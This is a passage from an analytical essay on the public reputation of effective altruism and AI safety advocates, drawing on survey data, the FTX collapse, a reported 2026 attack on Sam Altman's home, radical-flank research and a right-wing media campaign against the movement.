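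YouGov reported from a survey of 1,000 people that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism. In *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?*, Rethink Priorities called this figure "exceptionally unlikely to be true". In its own survey of 6,130 people, 19% had claimed to know the term, but only 2.6% passed the strictest checks.

Bostrom's "mere ripples" passage can hardly have turned the American public against longtermism, since so few people know who he is. It hurt longtermism's reputation among critics, journalists and philosophers, who knew the movement well enough to complete all three steps.

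Only 1–2% of the 5,600 respondents, about 60 to 110 people, knew of effective altruism. Of these, 65% to 70% felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative. The researchers gave everyone else a short description, and 57% of them liked the idea, 36% were neutral and 7% disliked it. The description began with reason, evidence and cost-effective charities and mentioned AI only at the end, and a hostile journalist would describe the movement differently.

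Support was already slipping, especially among Republicans. The previous round of Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* surveyed 4,890 adults in summer 2024. Among Republicans who didn't know of the movement, 59% liked its description in that round, compared with 50% in 2025. Among Democrats the share fell from 73% to 67%. Both declines came more than a year before the September warnings.

### What the collapse of FTX changed

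The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 was the hardest test of whether one person's conduct can ruin a movement's public reputation. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had publicly championed effective altruism and said he went into finance to make money he could give away. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud.

Most people never connected effective altruism with Bankman-Fried or FTX. In 2025, 20% of Americans had heard of Bankman-Fried and 16% had heard of FTX, many times the share who could explain effective altruism. Rethink Priorities' polling in the months after FTX collapsed found that few people knew of the movement even then, and about 99% of those who did know of it did not mention FTX.

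The few people who knew of both effective altruism and FTX thought less of the movement. Among those who passed the strict test in 2025, people who had heard of FTX gave effective altruism an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among people who had not. In the 2024 round, nine people mentioned FTX when they explained the term "effective altruism". All nine viewed the movement negatively, and they made up more than half of the people who did.

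Some of that gap may have other causes. People who have heard of FTX probably follow the news more closely, and some may have learned of effective altruism only through the scandal, so they had no earlier opinion to change. Still, one would expect a gap of about a point if spillover happens once a listener completes all three steps.

The collapse also hurt the movement's standing among its own members. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities surveyed effective altruists, and around half said the crisis had made them concerned about the leaders of its central organisations. Their average satisfaction with the community fell by 0.5 to 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10. In a follow-up survey of 398 people a year later, 31% said they had stopped using the movement's name while still promoting its ideas. People who had left in disgust were unlikely to answer, so these surveys probably understate the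 damage.

If the FTX fraud, which had a great many victims, changed few minds outside the movement, one clumsy sentence about wrongful arrests should change fewer, unless people first learn of the speaker and the movement from the same news story.

### Names that people dislike on sight

Rethink Priorities also showed about 2,100 US adults either names such as "effective altruism" and "longtermism", descriptions without the names, or both. Longtermism did worst in all three groups. "Global catastrophic risk reduction" was among the better-liked names, just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving". In a separate study, about 1,200 British adults rated names with their descriptions on a seven-point scale. AI safety averaged 6.00, global catastrophic risk reduction 5.95 and longtermism 4.75.

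For most participants this dislike can't have been spillover, because only 5% of Americans in the 2025 survey claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than claimed to know the made-up term. The description was unpopular even without the name, so people seem to dislike both the word and the idea of prioritizing a future hundreds or thousands of years away.

A speaker who introduces herself as a longtermist may therefore lose some goodwill before she compares any harms. The tests probably exaggerate this loss, because each person rated several items side by side, which invites comparison. In ordinary life, listeners would hear only her introduction.

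### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, according to federal charges, a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that he was carrying kerosene, a lighter and a document about killing Altman that mentioned humanity's "impending extinction". Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder.

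He had also posted on the public Discord server of PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and described his involvement. He had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None openly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack, and a moderator began deleting his messages but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

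Whether the man belonged to PauseAI depends on what counts as membership. Shapira, a PauseAI member who condemned the attack, called him a member "in the sense that they joined the Discord". Fortune's headline for Goldman (2026), *Pause AI and Stop AI*, introduced the two organisations as "anti-AI groups facing questions after the attack". A reader who had never heard of PauseAI would learn of the group and its link to the attack at the same time.

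Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who advised the White House on AI, made the third step explicit. "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," he wrote. Brooke Jenkins, San Francisco's district attorney, spoke more generally of "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. The Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026) quotes Altman's plea to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", from a blog post that also called people's anxiety about AI justified.

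Some people answered Krishnan on social media by pointing out that AI executives give similar warnings. Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement, so if saying that AI could kill everyone is incitement, he shares the blame. PauseAI called it "opportunistic" to use a lone individual to discredit peaceful campaigners. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026) quotes the head of the Future of Life Institute as saying that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI.

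Agustín Covarrubias, who co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, was more careful. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but said that arguments about stakes this high "can be misinterpreted as justification for extreme action". That is hard to deny, since someone who accepts the expected-loss argument and sees no limits on what one may do to prevent the loss could talk himself into a crime. Such a crime doesn't follow from the argument, because burning one executive's house would not stop anyone from building AI, but a frightened reader may not reason that far.

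In a 2023 article for TIME, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an international treaty to halt advanced AI, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on data centres that broke it. Shapira recalls Marc Andreessen seizing on the word "airstrikes" as proof that the movement was violent. The dispute resurfaced after the attack, when Shapira debated the article with Steven Balik, an activist short seller, who said that Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff". Shapira replied that Yudkowsky had described how governments would enforce a treaty. Shapira is right about the article, since every treaty backed by force carries such a threat. But people can easily quote "airstrikes" without mentioning the treaty, and doing so can make a whole community sound dangerous.

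Things other than extinction talk also lead people to threaten others over AI. Days before the attack, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and a note at the scene read "No data centers". Researchers at Princeton's Bridging Divides Initiative counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres.

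Not everyone outside the AI world seemed disgusted by the attack. *'This Should Be a Nightly Occurrence'* (Sulkin, 2026) collected online comments from people who thought Altman deserved it. Transformer similarly reported that AI safety insiders rebuked the attacker while many outsiders seemed thrilled. Angry comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and no pollster appears to have asked people about PauseAI before and after the attack.

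Organisations still plainly believe in spillover. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down. The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Its decision to act on words alone shows how seriously it took the risk to its reputation, but not how many people had heard the clips.

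### Whether extremists help or hurt moderates

Sociologists call the extreme faction of a movement its radical flank, and they disagree about whether it makes the moderates look reasonable by contrast or makes the whole movement look mad. In a 1984 study of American civil rights organisations, Herbert Haines found that moderate groups received more money from outside donors as radical groups became more prominent. His evidence is historical, and donors in those years had other reasons to give.

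Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people, published in 2022. One experiment was about the animal rights movement and the other was about the climate movement. Participants who read about a faction that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, supported the moderate faction more than participants who didn't, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Reading about a faction with radical demands did not have this effect.

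Some evidence points the other way. In a 2019 paper, Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza studied a riot that broke out in Barcelona while a survey was under way there. Support for the 15-M protest movement was about 12 percentage points lower among people interviewed after the riot than among those interviewed before it. The study designs may explain the difference, since participants in the experiments read about two separate factions and could prefer one of them, while people in Barcelona gave their opinion of one movement.

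That distinction matters for PauseAI and similar groups. A violent act might make peaceful campaigners look moderate to people who can tell them apart from the attackers. But most Americans probably could not name any AI safety organisation, so when a headline links PauseAI with a firebomb, they know of no moderate faction to compare it with.

Radical-flank research applies better to acts than to statements. A statement that weighs one harm against another is closer to a radical demand than to a radical tactic, and in the experiments radical demands did not help moderates. Unlike a demand, it also reveals how the speaker values other people. When Altman says the world should accept "some bad things", a more careful executive may look better by comparison, or listeners may decide that Altman has said what all AI executives think. Nobody seems to have tested which happens. The second outcome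 is more likely when the moderates privately agree with the speaker's ranking of harms and differ only in tact. Many people in the AI safety community would agree with Geoffrey Hinton's ranking in this way.

### The campaign against effective altruism

The attacks that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 linked his post to effective altruism for people who had never heard of the movement. According to DataRepublican, a blogger on the American right, the post spread, prominent Democrats and executives took it up, and right-wing influencers on X began to ask whether the whole thing was a campaign. The blogger writes that they traced the money behind nonprofits such as the evaluator METR, and "a label kept popping up": effective altruism.

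DataRepublican argues that the movement values future lives as much as present ones and doesn't treat human beings as special. As evidence, the blogger cites Rethink Priorities research comparing the moral weight of different species, and reads it as making one human equal to 32 shrimp. The blogger also says effective altruists let even a tiny chance of extinction outweigh everything else, and would use "any means necessary" to stop AI.

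Part of this is a fair objection, which critics of the expected-loss argument had already made about alien invasions. The last claim is much weaker, because DataRepublican infers how effective altruists would behave from the logic of their philosophy without showing that many of them reason this way. DataRepublican also concedes in the post that the shrimp researchers were careful to say they were not setting absolute ratios of worth.

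The wider campaign dropped such caveats. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families", that the New York Post called it a "wacky cult", and that Donald Trump's adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". A comparison that researchers had hedged had become a taboo trade-off in which families lost. Curi and Caputo's *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026) reports an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism".

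Émile Torres, whose politics are very different, reached a similarly harsh verdict. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls the movement "a dangerous cult" and argues mostly from its leaders' conduct. Torres says that MacAskill steered Bankman-Fried towards making money in order to give it away, and that prominent effective altruists misled the public about how modestly Bankman-Fried lived. Torres also criticises the movement's main umbrella organisation for secretly buying a "literal castle" in Oxfordshire for $18.5 million, and compares its leaders to televangelists.

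If Torres's facts are right, they count against those leaders and the organisations that protected them. They count less against the thousands of ordinary donors who never met Bankman-Fried, some of whom learned of the purchase from Torres. Torres would answer that the movement's doctrine of judging acts by their results made the misconduct likely. That is a claim about how typical the misconduct was of the movement. Surveys of members after FTX are slightly relevant to it, because about half of the respondents said the scandal had made them worry about their own leaders.

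The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleged in October that effective altruists had orchestrated the calls for a slowdown. Much of its evidence concerns personal ties. One organiser of a group that supported the July "Pacing the Frontier" letter had held an account on the movement's forum since 2015 and spoken at one of its conferences in 2016. Such ties show that people knew each other, but not that they planned the calls together. The article also says that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, currently leads the Future of Life Institute, although Anthony Aguirre was its president and chief executive when it condemned the April attack.

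The other side made a matching accusation. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) claims that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks on people who warn about AI because they wanted the technology left unregulated. It concedes that many well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Money on either side explains why a message spreads but doesn't settle whether it is true.

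### Voters, officials, reporters and possible allies

The campaign's effect on voters is unknown, because no pollster seems to have published a survey of feelings about effective altruism since September 2026. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which 33% of Americans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans. The campaign had evidently not made the idea seem ridiculous to everyone. But people can accept a warning while disliking those who give it, and the poll didn't ask about the people giving this one.

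Officials are a small audience, and almost all who work on AI have heard of effective altruism. Transformer quotes a former Biden official who told Politico that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil". The remark predates Coxon's resignation. Officials also have their own motives. Krishnan and Sacks came to government from technology investment, and opponents of regulation have good reason to treat the most embarrassing effective altruist as typical. A campaigner who chooses her words well gives them less to quote, but they can still quote other effective altruists.

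Reporters matter because they can supply a reader with all three steps at once, but their coverage isn't always hostile. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) included critics who thought the administration's attacks distracted from growing public concern about AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that "people are curious to learn about us now" and pointed to attendance at a New York conference in October. But he has an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, and people who attend such a conference already like the movement.

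Possible allies seem to judge the community more by its overall behavior than by any one speaker. Transformer cites a survey, taken about two years earlier, of 17 AI safety experts whose biggest complaints included insularity. Richard Ngo, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders find it hard to tell the community's stated motives from a deliberate pursuit of power. Daniel Filan, now a researcher at METR, suggested imagining that people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. DataRepublican later made a hostile version of Ngo's point, writing that power was "the only thing they truly crave".

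That suspicion comes from who funds whom and who works where, so better phrasing won't remove it. But the suspicion doesn't put off every ally. In February 2026, three years after the "airstrikes" article, Bernie Sanders met Nate Soares and Yudkowsky at their institute's offices in Berkeley.

Rethink Priorities could measure the effect of the autumn's attacks by repeating its 2025 questions, since it already has two rounds of answers from before the attacks. It would also need to ask people where they had heard of effective altruism, and to describe the movement to some of them in its critics' words.
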